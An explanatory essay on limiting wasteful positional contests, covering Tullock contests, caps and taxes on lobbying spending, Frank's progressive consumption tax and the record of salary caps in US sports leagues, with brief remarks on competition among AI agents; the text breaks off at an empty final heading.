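# Limits on positional contests, and what they suggest for competition among AI agents

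## What is a positional contest, and why does it escalate?

In a positional contest, the reward depends on rank against rivals, not on the absolute level reached. Elections, lawsuits, league championships and patent races are examples. A political party that doubles its advertising gains votes if its opponent's advertising stays the same, but if the opponent doubles its advertising too, the result is much as before and both have spent more. Societies have tried to curb such spending with salary caps in sport, limits on campaign money, arms treaties, lotteries and taxes. The same problem can arise among AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal, such as buying, bidding or trading) when they act for rival owners.

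### Positional goods and positional externalities

Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976, and the economist Robert Frank later used it to explain wasteful competition. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class?* (2004), Frank defines a positional good as one whose utility depends on how it compares with others in the same category. His example is a suit for a job interview, which is good if it compares well with what the other candidates wear. If some candidates start buying custom-tailored suits, the others make a weaker impression in the clothes they already own and may do best to spend more too. Once everyone has done so, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money. A positional externality is the loss that one contestant's extra effort imposes on others by lowering their relative standing.

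Most goods are positional to some degree. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* illustrates the range with two choices. Most people say they would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. However, most say they would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. The choices are hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people care more about rank in housing than in leisure.

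Frank attributes escalation to that difference and compares it to a military arms race. Two rival nations divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than the rival is uncomfortable, but a less well-armed nation can lose its independence, so both shift resources into weapons and neither becomes safer. If rank mattered as much in consumption as in weapons, the disadvantage of consuming less than the rival would exactly offset the advantage of being better armed, and there would be no arms race. The waste is therefore what contestants give up elsewhere. In Frank's domestic example, people end up with too much housing and too little leisure.

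Other economists dispute the size of these losses. The mechanism does not depend on envy, because even a family that cares nothing for its neighbours' opinion has to keep up with local house prices to get its children into a school of average quality. Frank and two colleagues compared 181 US school districts in 2000, measuring inequality as the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. An increase of one in that ratio was associated with a median house price about $38,000 higher, after adjusting for median income, retired residents and school spending. The average price in the sample was just under $125,000. Frank's account predicts this pattern, but a comparison across places at a single date cannot establish that inequality caused the higher prices.

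### Hockey helmets

The best-known example of contestants who want a limit but will not observe it alone comes from ice hockey and predates Frank's papers. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) draws on a 1969 *Newsweek* report written after a stick blow to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. He quotes a player who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one because the others didn't: "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them." Another player, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone thought, but Schelling adds that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

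A column in the *Taipei Times* (2005) explains the incentive to play without a helmet. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which slightly raises his team's chance of winning at some risk to himself. Once opponents also take off their helmets, the advantage disappears but the risk remains. The column also claims that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but it cites no particular ballot, so the player's remark in *Newsweek* is firmer evidence.

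Schelling's article treats helmets as one case of a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by refusing restraint whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others restrain themselves. Schelling uses *k* for the smallest number of people who gain by restraining themselves together even if no one else does. If *k* equals the whole population, an agreement benefits its members only if it binds everybody. If *k* is smaller, a partial agreement can benefit its members, although those who stay outside do better still.

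Making an action compulsory can also change what it means. Bobby Hull, a Chicago hockey star, said players avoided helmets out of vanity, and a player who chooses to wear one may look cowardly. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet, because the league requires it.

### The Tullock contest

Wearing a helmet is a yes-or-no choice, but in most contests the contestants choose an amount. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock introduced a model of such contests that much later work builds on. In its simplest form, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no contestant gets its spending back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the general results behind the figures below.

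Two equal rivals spend *x* and *y* to compete for a prize worth 100. The first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected net gain is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. Spending one more unit is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of winning by more than one percentage point. The first rival's best reply to *y* is therefore *x* = 10√*y* − *y*.

Suppose both contestants begin by spending 1. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 49. The best reply to 1 is 9, and a contestant who moves to 9 while its rival stays at 1 wins 90% of the time. Its expected net gain rises by 32, while its rival's falls by 40. The rival's loss is the positional externality. The rival's best reply to 9 is 21, the best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and the sequence settles at 25. At that point, neither side can gain by changing its spending alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.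 Both again have an even chance, but each one's expected net gain is now 25 instead of 49.

Escalation in this model is limited. A contestant's best reply rises with a rival's spending until the rival spends 25, then falls, reaching zero when the rival spends 100. But total spending rises with the number of contestants. With *n* equal contestants, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*², so ten contestants spend 9 each and 90 in total. Each has a one in ten chance of winning 100, and so an expected net gain of 1. If anyone can enter, contestants will keep entering until that gain falls to what they could earn elsewhere. Five enter if the alternative is worth 4, and ten enter if it is worth 1.

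When shares of spending decide a contest, nobody's odds change if every contestant cuts its spending by the same proportion. Two rivals have even odds whether they spend 25 each or 5 each, but at 5 each they keep 40 more between them. Corchón also describes models in which the absolute gap between contestants counts. In those models, a proportional cut among unequal rivals narrows the gap and helps the weaker one. How much contestants spend also depends on how strongly spending affects their chance of success. Tullock's general version raises each contestant's spending to a power before taking shares. With a power of one half, two equal rivals spend 12.5 each. With a power of zero, the contest is a pure lottery and nobody has a reason to spend.

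Such figures do not fit real contests closely. Lobbyists often spend very little on policies worth a great deal, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox, while participants in laboratory contests tend to overspend. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) shows that both can occur if each further unit of winnings matters less to contestants than the one before. People then fight hard for small prizes, such as those in a laboratory, and relatively weakly for large ones. The result is theoretical and does not establish that this is the true cause. The format of a contest also matters. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that in contests made up of several battles the expected total effort stays below the value of the prize. The bound depends on the minimum number of battles needed to end the contest,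 which is four in a best-of-seven series. Tullock's simple model is therefore a good guide to the direction in which rivals push each other, but not to how much effort they make.

### An agent that stops at "enough"

A satisficing agent stops once a result is good enough instead of seeking the best possible one. In many tasks it loses little by stopping. For example, an agent that books an adequate hotel room loses only the difference between that room and the best one. It loses more in a positional contest, because the result of a given effort depends on what the rival does next.

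Suppose contestant A in the two-player example decides to spend only 10, while B continues to maximise its net gain. B then does best by spending about 21.6. A wins about 32% of the time, and its net gain is smaller than if it had also kept maximising. The table shows this case beside two others, with all amounts in the same units as the prize.

| | A spends | B spends | A's chance of winning | A's expected net gain | B's expected net gain |
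|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise, no cap | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| A stops at 10, no cap | 10 | 21.6 | 32% | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| Cap of 10 on both | 10 | 10 | 50% | 40 | 40 |

The cap doesn't change A's behaviour. It only stops B from spending as much as it would like, which restores A's even chance of winning. Limits on the contest therefore matter to anyone who wants satisficing AI agents, because without a limit, an owner who compares agents by how often they win has a reason to replace the moderate one.

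A satisficing agent that defines "enough" as an even chance of winning has to match whatever its rival spends. If the rival keeps making its best reply to the agent's current spending, both end up spending 25, as two maximisers would. Satisficing saves effort here only if "enough" refers to the agent's own spending, and then less restrained rivals can outspend it.

The table also shows that whether B benefits from a cap depends on its opponent. B gains 15 from the cap against another maximiser but loses almost 7 against a satisficer, in which case it would do better to argue for an open contest.

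### When the effort is useful

In the contests described so far, effort only changes who wins. Corchón separates contests like these, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from those that produce something of value to society, such as research and development. A planner concerned with social welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidise many of the second.

Many contests fall in between. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* points out that in sport, greater effort by the competitors can allow the organiser to charge more for admission, so the prize grows with the effort. Suppose that in the two-player example each unit spent adds 0.2 to the prize. The rivals then spend 31.25 each. Capping each rival's spending at 10 saves them 42.5 in total and shrinks the prize by 8.5, so they are still better off. But if spectators, patients or customers also benefit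 from the effort, their loss counts too, and it can exceed the saving.

A contest may also be useful because it identifies the better contestant. In Corchón's model, a contestant with half its rival's costs wins two times in three. A cap of 10 on both makes the odds even. In a contest for a procurement contract, the less efficient supplier would then win more often than it would without the cap. The harm from a limit is small when it hardly matters who wins, as with interview suits, and may be large when it matters a great deal.

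A limit may also serve the contestants at everyone else's expense. Schelling warns that the people looking for a way to discipline their own choices may be conspirators organising a monopoly, in which case their success harms their customers.

### Five questions about a limit

Limits on positional contests take very different forms, from a league's payroll rule to an unwritten custom. Five questions make them comparable.

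A limit may cover total spending, a single input or a piece of equipment. A limit on amounts has an effect only if it is binding, meaning that it is below what at least one contestant would otherwise spend. For the two equal rivals above, a cap of 30 changes nothing, while a cap of 10 saves each of them 15. In some contests between unequal rivals, a binding cap raises total spending.

Job candidates who would all prefer cheaper suits have no practical way to negotiate a limit with one another. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) argues that the state may sometimes step in, on John Stuart Mill's principle that it may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Custom can also set limits. *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (2012), a chapter first printed in 1998, discusses norms of modest consumption alongside formal rules such as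 random drug tests for athletes, and describes economic forces that have broken down many such norms. Agreement is hardest when contestants differ, because the strongest may have the least reason to accept a limit. Equal rivals all gain if a coin toss replaces the contest, but Corchón's formulas imply that a contestant who values the prize at 300, against a rival who values it at 100, expects about 169 from the contest and only 150 from the coin toss.

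Schelling notes that enforcement usually depends on whether an overseer can monitor individual choices or only their total. Spectators can see when a player isn't wearing a helmet, but a loaded gun can be hidden, and it may be impossible to find out who polluted a public pond.

Contestants usually have several ways to compete. A football club can recruit better players, build better facilities or train harder. If employers told every candidate to wear a plain shirt, candidates would stop competing on suits but could spend the money on interview coaching instead. This movement of effort from a limited input to an unlimited one, called substitution, can undo a limit even when everybody obeys it.

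*Can contestants leave?* A limit binds only those who stay under it, and its success can make leaving more attractive. In Schelling's example of an international ration on whaling, a crew outside the scheme catches more whales the more the other crews hold back. If enough crews hunt without restraint, those that hold back will not benefit from doing so, however many of them there are. In sport or trading, contestants leave by moving to a rival league or exchange that has no such limit, and even the possibility of leaving gives them leverage over whoever writes the rules.

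## Does a cap or a tax lower the total spent on a contest?

In the Tullock contest, a cap of 10 on each of two equal rivals cuts their total spending from 50 to 20. But in some contests between unequal rivals, a cap raises total spending. A tax affects effort more consistently, but contestants may still pay as much as before, with part of the money going to the government.

### Two lobbyists and one prize

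*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) gives the standard example of a cap that raises spending. It models lobbying as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Two lobbyists want the same political prize, such as a government contract or a military base. Ethics laws prevent the politician from selling it openly, so she gives it to whoever spends more on her. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, the bigger spender only has better odds of winning.

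Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog, and both know this. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If the underdog bids 20, the favourite can win by bidding slightly more, and the underdog must then bid higher or drop out. Once the underdog drops out, the favourite can win with a bid near zero, so it becomes worthwhile for the underdog to bid again. In equilibrium, both therefore choose their bids at random.

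The favourite is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 50. The underdog bids nothing half the time, and otherwise it too is equally likely to bid any amount up to 50. If the underdog bids 30, it wins 60% of the time. That chance is worth 30 to it, so it breaks even, as it does with any other bid up to 50. If the favourite bids 30, it wins 80% of the time and expects a net gain of 50, as it does from any other bid in the range. On average, the favourite spends 25 and the underdog 12.5, for a total of 37.5, and the favourite wins 75% of the time.

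This total is low because the favourite deters the underdog. The underdog will never pay more than 50, and the favourite can always match that and still profit. The underdog therefore often stays out, which lets the favourite bid less too.

### How a cap can raise the total

Now suppose that nobody may bid more than 24. The favourite can no longer outbid an underdog who bids 24, and a tie gives each an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 25 to the underdog and 50 to the favourite, so by bidding 24 the underdog gains 1 on average and the favourite gains 26. Anyone who bids less against a rival's 24 loses for certain, so both bid 24 and the total rises to 48. The cap lowers the favourite's average spending by only 1, while the underdog's nearly doubles. The table applies Che and Gale's formulas to several caps.

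| Cap on each bid | Expected total spent | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's expected net gain | Underdog's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 26 | 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 50% | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 15 |

A cap between 25 and 50 changes the individual bids but not the average total or the odds. With a cap of 40, the favourite bids exactly 40 two times in five and the underdog does so one time in five. Neither bids between 30 and 40, because raising such a bid to 40 would add more to expected winnings than to the bid. Each contestant's average bid is the same as with no cap. With a cap below 25, both contestants always bid the cap, so the total is twice the cap, which is lower than the uncapped average of 37.5 only if the cap is below 18.75.

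A cap can reduce spending and still leave the contestants worse off together. At a cap of 15, they spend 7.5 less in total, but their combined net gain falls from 50 to 45 because the prize goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less. Their combined gain rises only if the cap is below 12.5. The favourite loses from any cap below 25, so it has no reason to agree to one.

Whether the change in odds is harmful depends on what the prize is worth to society. Che and Gale consider a company that competes against a large, scattered group such as consumers. Each consumer hopes the others will pay for the lobbying, so the group spends less than the prize is worth to its members. A cap that helps the group win may do good even if it raises spending.

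Extra contestants make a cap less effective at reducing total spending. With no cap, only the two lobbyists who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third values it at 45. A cap of 14 would limit the first two to a total of 28, but it also lets the third bid 14 for a one in three chance of winning, which is worth 15 to that lobbyist. All three then bid 14, for a total of 42, compared with 37.5 without a cap.

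The result also depends on how decisive spending is. In a Tullock contest with the same values of 100 and 50, the favourite spends 22.2 and the underdog 11.1. A cap of 20 raises the underdog's spending slightly, to about 11.6, but the total still falls from 33.3 to 31.6. No cap can raise the total in that contest, because the favourite cannot guarantee a win by spending a little more than the underdog, and the underdog is less discouraged to begin with.

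Real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions. Che and Gale call this consistent with their model but not conclusive, because other things changed in those years and donors had indirect ways to give.

### When nobody knows who will be the favourite

Legislators usually write a spending rule before they know who will compete under it, so *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) examines a cap's average effect across the contests it might govern. The paper proves that a lower cap always lowers expected total spending, even though it may raise spending in some of those contests. For example, a cap of 24 raises total spending by 10.5 when one lobbyist values the prize at 100 and the other at 50. When both value it at 100, the same cap lowers total spending from 100 to 48.

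Under a further assumption about how values are distributed, Matějka and colleagues find that the best cap is zero, which turns the contest into a lottery. Suppose that each of two lobbyists values the prize at some figure from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and only that lobbyist knows it. With no cap, the winner values the prize at 66.7 on average, but the two together spend an average of 33.3, which leaves a net gain of 33.3. A lottery gives the prize to someone who values it at 50 on average, without any spending. Competition does pick out the lobbyist with more to gain, but in this case that raises the winner's average value by only 16.7, which is less than the 33.3 spent.

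The proof assumes that every lobbyist's value is drawn from the same distribution, so that nobody is the favourite in advance. This makes it more reassuring for a new market than for one in which the same company is stronger every time. It also assumes that each further unit of spending costs a contestant the same as the one before. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, report that Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela found that a cap can raise spending when costs are convex, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last, even if the contestants are alike in advance. A plausible reason is that a cap spreads effort more evenly, and with convex costs two contestants who each do 10 units bear less total cost than one who does 20.

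### Caps that contestants can exceed

All these results assume a hard cap, backed by penalties meant to make exceeding it pointless. Kaplan and Wettstein instead study limits that contestants can get past at extra cost. After Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, the authorities fined his party $3.2 million for breaking the campaign spending cap and raising $1.2 million illegally, but the fine did not change the result. The University of Oregon obeyed strict limits on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a luxurious football locker room. In British football, players said that clubs had got around an earlier salary cap with cash in brown paper envelopes. These cases involve, in turn, a fine for overspending, a switch to spending the limits did not cover, and weak enforcement. Kaplan and Wettstein treat all three as increases in the cost of competing.

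A soft cap is a limit that contestants can exceed at a price or through listed exceptions. For example, the lobbyists with values of 100 and 50 might be allowed to bid more than 24 if they pay a fine equal to the excess. The underdog is still willing to pay up to 50 in total, but 13 of that would now go on the fine, leaving a bid of 37. The favourite can still outbid it, so the odds stay at 75% to 25%. Expected bids fall from 37.5 to about 32.4, but expected fines are about 5.1, so the total cost is still 37.5.

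The total doesn't change because each contestant is in effect choosing how much cost to bear. If both face the same schedule of fines, the one that bears more cost always makes the higher bid. The contest in costs is therefore the same as before, and the fine only lowers the bid a contestant can make at a given cost.

A soft cap leaves the contestants no better or worse off, while the politician loses what the treasury collects in fines. If contestants switch to another way of competing, the outcome depends on whether anyone else values the new way. Kaplan and Wettstein note that a football recruit would rather have money than the use of a new gym, but that the rest of society might prefer universities to attract athletes with gyms. A penalty that brings in no money, such as a ban from future competition, could replace useful bidding with a loss that benefits no one.

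Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, accept this result for fines but show that it can fail for other penalties when one lobbyist raises money more cheaply than the other. Suppose both value the prize at 100, and the stronger lobbyist raises each unit at half the weaker one's cost. With no cap, their expected total cost is 50. A cap of 50, with a fine equal to any spending above it, leaves the total at 50 because the stronger lobbyist also raises the money for its fines at half the cost. If the penalty is instead a risk of prison that both find equally unpleasant, equivalent to one unit of cost for each unit of excess spending, the stronger lobbyist loses part of its advantage, because raising money more cheaply doesn't reduce that penalty. The weaker one then competes harder, and the expected total cost rises to 62.5.

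Substituting effort for money can have the same effect. A good fund-raiser relies more on money and a weaker one more on its own effort, so a cap on money may bind only the good fund-raiser. It then has to replace some money with effort, which it uses less efficiently. Its advantage shrinks and total cost rises, as under the original hard cap. A soft cap therefore leaves total cost unchanged only if it preserves the balance between rivals, and the same rule for both may not do that.

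### Taxing the contest

A tax on every unit spent works like a soft cap set at zero. In the all-pay auction with values of 100 and 50, a 100% tax halves the expected total of the bids from 37.5 to 18.75, and the government collects another 18.75 in tax. The two lobbyists still pay 37.5 between them on average, and their odds of winning do not change.

The same thing happens in the Tullock contest. With no tax, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. Under a 100% tax, each unit of effort costs 2, so the rivals compete as they would for a prize worth 50, and each buys 12.5 units. Each still spends 25, but half of that is tax. A 300% tax reduces effort to 6.25 units each, and each rival still spends 25.

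A cap is better for the contestants. Capping each at 12.5 produces the same effort as the 100% tax, but each contestant's expected net gain is 37.5 instead of 25, because no one pays the 12.5 in tax. If the government spends the revenue on something worth as much to the contestants, or returns it in equal payments regardless of how much tax each paid, they do equally well under either policy. If it wastes the revenue, the tax saves nothing, because contestants spend as much on effort and tax together as they did on effort alone before the tax.

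A tax spares the government from deciding how much competition is right in each contest. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman set out a test for choosing between controlling a price and controlling a quantity. He assumed that a regulator does not know exactly what compliance will cost, which in a contest could mean not knowing what the prize is worth. Suppose the regulator expects a prize of 100, but the true value could be 60 or 140. Under a 100% tax, each rival's effort would be 7.5 or 17.5, while a cap could hold it at 12.5 in either case.

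Weitzman's test compares how quickly the harm and the benefit of one more unit change as activity increases. A limit on quantity is safer if the harm changes faster, and a tax is better if the benefit does. Suppose each extra $100 that a job candidate spends on a suit does about the same harm to rivals. A tax equal to that harm then gives candidates the right incentive, whatever the job is worth to them. But if candidates were taking a stimulant that is safe in small doses and dangerous in large ones, a tax set slightly too low could lead to serious harm, so a limit on the dose would be better.

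This test assumes that a quantity limit produces the intended quantity. In Che and Gale's auction, the cap limits each lobbyist's bid but not the total, so a regulator who set a cap of 24 to restrain spending would increase total spending.

### Frank's progressive consumption tax

Robert Frank proposes a tax for the largest positional contest, in which households compete over houses, cars and other visible goods. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* compares this tax to government charges on polluters. Frank would tax a household's total consumption rather than particular luxuries. The tax office can calculate consumption by subtracting savings from income, so it does not need to see what the household buys.

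*Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* (McClure and Lee, 2024) describes the version of the tax that Frank published in 1999. Taxable consumption is income minus savings, the tax itself and a $30,000 allowance. The rate is 20% on the first $40,000 and rises in steps to 70% on the portion between $500,000 and $1 million. A family that earns $90,000 and saves $12,000 would pay $8,000 in tax and have $70,000 to spend. If it saved another $12,000, its tax would fall to $6,000 and it would have $60,000 to spend, so each extra $12 saved would reduce its spending by only $10. A household in the 70% band would need $1,700 of income for another $1,000 of consumption.

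Frank proposes steep top rates because the tax has to influence the people who consume the most, whose purchases raise the standard for those below them. He avoids a list of luxuries because deciding what belonged on it would lead to endless and wasteful political argument. The tax also treats saving differently from an income tax. In a 2015 article excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Research Scholar Robert Frank argues in favor of a consumption tax*, Frank argues that high income tax rates choke off saving and investment, while high rates on consumption encourage them.

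Frank has called the result "money for nothing". He argues that if everyone at the top builds a somewhat smaller mansion, their houses keep the same rank and the government gains revenue. Likewise, in the two-player contest, effort falls, the odds stay the same and revenue replaces part of the waste. But the claim depends on the spending being largely positional and the revenue going to something better.

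### Objections to the tax

Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, attack both assumptions from a libertarian position. They accept that positional goods are scarce, but argue that Frank overstates the waste and overlooks voluntary ways of reducing it. In their view, his estimate relies on doubtful comparisons of happiness over time and on the idea that winner-take-all markets are widespread. They put the burden of proof on Frank because he wants the state to use coercion.

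The uncertainty about size makes it hard to set the right tax rate. A pollution charge should match the harm that each unit of pollution does, but Frank chose his top rates to be high enough to change behaviour. His house-price comparison across US school districts doesn't show whether 70% or 30% is closer to the right rate.

Another objection concerns leisure, which a consumption tax makes more attractive because free time isn't taxed. Kashdan and Klein doubt that leisure is much less positional than the consumption Frank wants to tax. If people compete just as hard over holidays as over cars, the tax only moves the contest. The survey evidence favours Frank here, including his hypothetical choices between houses and holidays. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, maintains that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* lacked evidence comparing such activities, but cites other data, including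 a survey of a random sample of Swedes by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007). On average, respondents treated income and cars as highly positional, but not leisure or car safety. People may still compete over leisure in ways that surveys miss, such as the prestige of a destination, but the tax would cover travel spending.

Kashdan and Klein's objection about government is harder to answer. They question whether government activity is less positional than private spending, drawing on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as other people do. A tax on all consumption gives lobbyists fewer exemptions to fight over than a tax on listed luxuries would. But it does nothing to ensure that politicians spend the revenue well, and in the contest models the whole benefit of a tax depends on how they spend it. The revenue could also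 become the prize in a new lobbying contest.

Critics also argue that luxury spending funds innovation. Kashdan and Klein take up Friedrich Hayek's argument that rich buyers pay for early experiments with goods that later become cheap enough for everyone. McClure and Lee make the same argument using the Ford Model T, which cost $850 in 1909 and about $260 by 1924, when nearly half of US households owned one. They ask what would have happened if a tax on positional goods had discouraged Henry Ford and other early carmakers.

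*On Positional Consumption and Technological Innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010) summarises Frank's answer in *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously* (2006). In the short run, Frank argues, the tax would shift spending from consumption to investment, which also drives innovation, without changing the total. In the long run, higher investment would raise incomes until people consumed more than they would have without the tax. The Model T's history does not settle the disagreement, because it shows that a luxury became cheap but not how much a tax would have delayed this.

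Bernardino and Araújo point out that the effect of positional consumption on innovation depends on which feature of a good brings status. If buyers compete over a car's performance or comfort, manufacturers have a reason to improve those features. If buyers compete over the brand name, the manufacturer may instead keep the price high so that few people can own the car. Bernardino and Araújo think it impractical to measure how much innovation positional consumption produces.

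Households could also compete in ways the tax does not reach. McClure and Lee quote an anonymous referee who suggested that parents unable to leave a fortune to their child might instead cultivate the social connections needed to get the child into an elite university. That effort would raise no tax revenue and could be more wasteful than the spending it replaced. No government has adopted Frank's tax, so there is no direct evidence of how much households would save and how much they would compete in other ways.

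## Have salary caps in team sports worked?

Sports leagues adopt salary caps to lower players' pay, keep clubs solvent and make results more even. North American leagues have used them since 1984, long enough for economists to check whether they achieve each aim. Caps have lowered pay, at least at first, but the evidence that they even out results is weak.

### How leagues limit payrolls

The National Football League (NFL) and the National Hockey League (NHL) have hard caps. *Salary Caps and Competitive Balance in Professional Sports Leagues* (Totty and Owens, 2011) lists the penalties for breaking them as fines, cancelled contracts and lost draft picks. A draft pick is a team's turn to choose among young players entering the league, so a team that loses one may be weaker for years.

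The National Basketball Association (NBA) has a soft cap. Its "Larry Bird exception" lets a team exceed the cap to keep a player whose rights it already holds. Another exception lets a team over the cap sign one player each season at the league's average salary. The NBA also has a luxury tax, which is a charge on payroll above a stated threshold. Major League Baseball (MLB) has a luxury tax but no cap.

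Leagues usually tie the cap to their revenue. *Two to Tango* (Vrooman, 2011) reports that in 2011 the NFL, NBA and NHL all set it at about 57% of revenue. Suppose a league of 30 teams takes in $9 billion and allots half to players. Each team may then spend up to $150 million on players, whether it plays in New York or Kansas City. Capped leagues also set a minimum, or floor, that every team must spend. In this example, a floor of 75% of the cap would be $112.5 million.

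Leagues also share revenue so that teams in small cities can afford better players. The table shows the rules up to 2023, taken from *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues* (Davis, Ransom and colleagues, 2026).

| League | Cap | Floor | Luxury tax | Local revenue that teams pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | Hard, since 1994 | Since 1994, now about 90% of the cap | None | 34% |
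| NHL | Hard, since 2005–06 | Since 2005–06, now about 74% of the cap | None | Only the ten richest teams contribute |
| NBA | Soft, since 1984–85 | Since 1999–2000, now about 90% of the cap | Since 2001–02 | 50% |
| MLB | None | None | 1997–99 and since 2003 | 48% |

### Pay and solvency

Totty and Owens argue that leagues introduced caps to cut owners' costs, whatever reasons the leagues gave in public. In 1976 NBA players won free agency, the right to change teams when a contract ends. Teams then bid up salaries, many got into financial difficulty, and the owners asked for a cap.

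The NHL is the clearest case of a cap lowering pay. Its owners shut down the 2004–05 season with a lockout, refusing to let players work until they accepted new terms. Vrooman reports that the resulting agreement cut every existing contract by 24% and reduced the players' share of revenue from 75% to 57%.

A cap tied to revenue does not hold pay down permanently, because it rises as the league earns more. By Vrooman's figures, payrolls in 2009 were between 53% and 58% of revenue in the three capped leagues and 55% in baseball, which had no cap. Baseball teams also spent about 10% of revenue on developing players in the minor leagues. Baseball therefore did not pay its major-league players a noticeably larger share, although figures from one year cannot show what the other leagues would have paid without caps.

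European football shows how fast pay can rise without a limit. Between 1997 and 2009 the English Premier League's revenue more than tripled, from €685 million to €2,326 million. Clubs' spending on players rose almost fivefold, from 47% of revenue to 67%. In Italy the share reached 73%. Only the German Bundesliga, which audits clubs before it licenses them, kept its share steady, at about 51%. Licensing may not be the only reason, because members control most German clubs, which gives wealthy owners less scope to subsidise them.

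### Why a cap may not even out results

In 1956 the economist Simon Rottenberg argued that players end up wherever they generate the most revenue, whoever has the right to decide where they play. A star sells more tickets and shirts in a large city than in a small one. Totty and Owens argue that if owners want profit, the large-city team still has more reason to acquire the star under a salary cap, because the cap leaves this difference in place.

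Caps do more to even out competition in Vrooman's model. Two clubs compete, and each one's share of wins equals its share of the talent, much as spending determines the odds in a Tullock contest. One club's market is worth twice as much as the other's. If both owners maximise profit, the larger club wins 67% of the time. A cap set at 44% of the average club's revenue lowers that figure to 50%.

Revenue sharing can undo the cap's effect. When clubs share the income from winning, each has less reason to pay for talent. The larger club's payroll eventually falls below the cap, so the cap no longer constrains it, and the club again wins 67% of its games. A payroll floor limits how much the smaller club can cut. With a floor at two-thirds of the cap, the larger club can outspend the smaller by at most three to two, so it wins no more than 60% of its games.

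The effect of revenue sharing depends on what owners want. If they spend everything they have on winning, revenue sharing by itself makes the clubs more equal, because it gives them similar amounts to spend.

### The record in four leagues

Davis and colleagues tested these rules on the NFL, NBA, NHL and MLB from 1967 to 2023. Their main measure of competitive balance divides the spread of teams' winning percentages by the spread expected if all teams were equally good. A ratio of 1 matches that expectation, and higher ratios mean less balance. The NFL averaged 1.55, MLB 1.81, the NHL 1.98 and the NBA 2.72. Two other measures track how concentrated wins are among a few teams.

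The researchers used a two-way fixed effects model, which removes lasting differences between leagues and any shock that affects all leagues in the same year, leaving how each league changed after adopting a rule. They also let each rule's effect vary with how much a league's home cities differ in population. These differences are smallest in baseball.

At baseball's level of disparity, a cap with a 75% floor improves all three measures, lowering the ratio by an estimated 0.54. At the levels of disparity in the NBA, NFL and NHL, a cap and floor raise the ratio by 0.45 to 0.68 and mostly have no clear effect on the other two measures.

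The baseball estimate is a projection, because MLB has never had a cap or a floor. None of the leagues that adopted them has ever had a disparity as low as baseball's average. With a 90% floor, the projected gain rises to 0.85, which is implausibly large. Subtracting it from baseball's average of 1.81 gives 0.96, which would mean more even results than equally good teams would produce by chance.

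Disparity differs mainly between leagues, so the model also cannot easily separate the effect of city size from the effects of other features of each sport. Vrooman's model does not explain why a cap and floor would make results less even where cities differ widely. Leagues may also adopt rules because their results are already becoming less even. Davis and colleagues therefore describe their findings as associations rather than proof of cause.

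To test whether the results could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random adoption dates, estimating how each rule's effect varied with city size. For salary floors, random dates produced an estimate as large as the real one in 3% to 4% of trials across all three measures. The figure was 6% to 17% for caps and 20% to 54% for luxury taxes. The evidence for a real effect is therefore strongest for floors. But only the NBA ever had a cap without a floor, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two rules well.

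Luxury taxes were associated with less even results in leagues whose cities differ widely, and had no clear effect in baseball. The unfavourable finding rests largely on basketball, since only the NBA and MLB have used these taxes, and it failed the test with random dates. The baseball result matches what theory predicts for caps that contestants can exceed, because a charge that falls equally on all rivals need not change their odds.

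Totty and Owens had earlier found no benefit from caps in the NBA, NFL and NHL between the late 1970s and 2010. On their preferred measure, caps were associated with less even results, mainly because of the NBA. They blame the exceptions that help a team keep its stars. Salary floors were also associated with less even results on that measure, but with more even results on one version of their other measure.

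The two studies also disagree about revenue sharing. Totty and Owens found that it made results more even in every version of their analysis, while Davis and colleagues found little effect. The later study has some advantages. It accounts for changes common to all leagues, and it measures how much revenue teams share, whereas the earlier one records only whether they share any. Neither study offers good evidence that a cap without a floor makes results more even.

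### Getting around the limit

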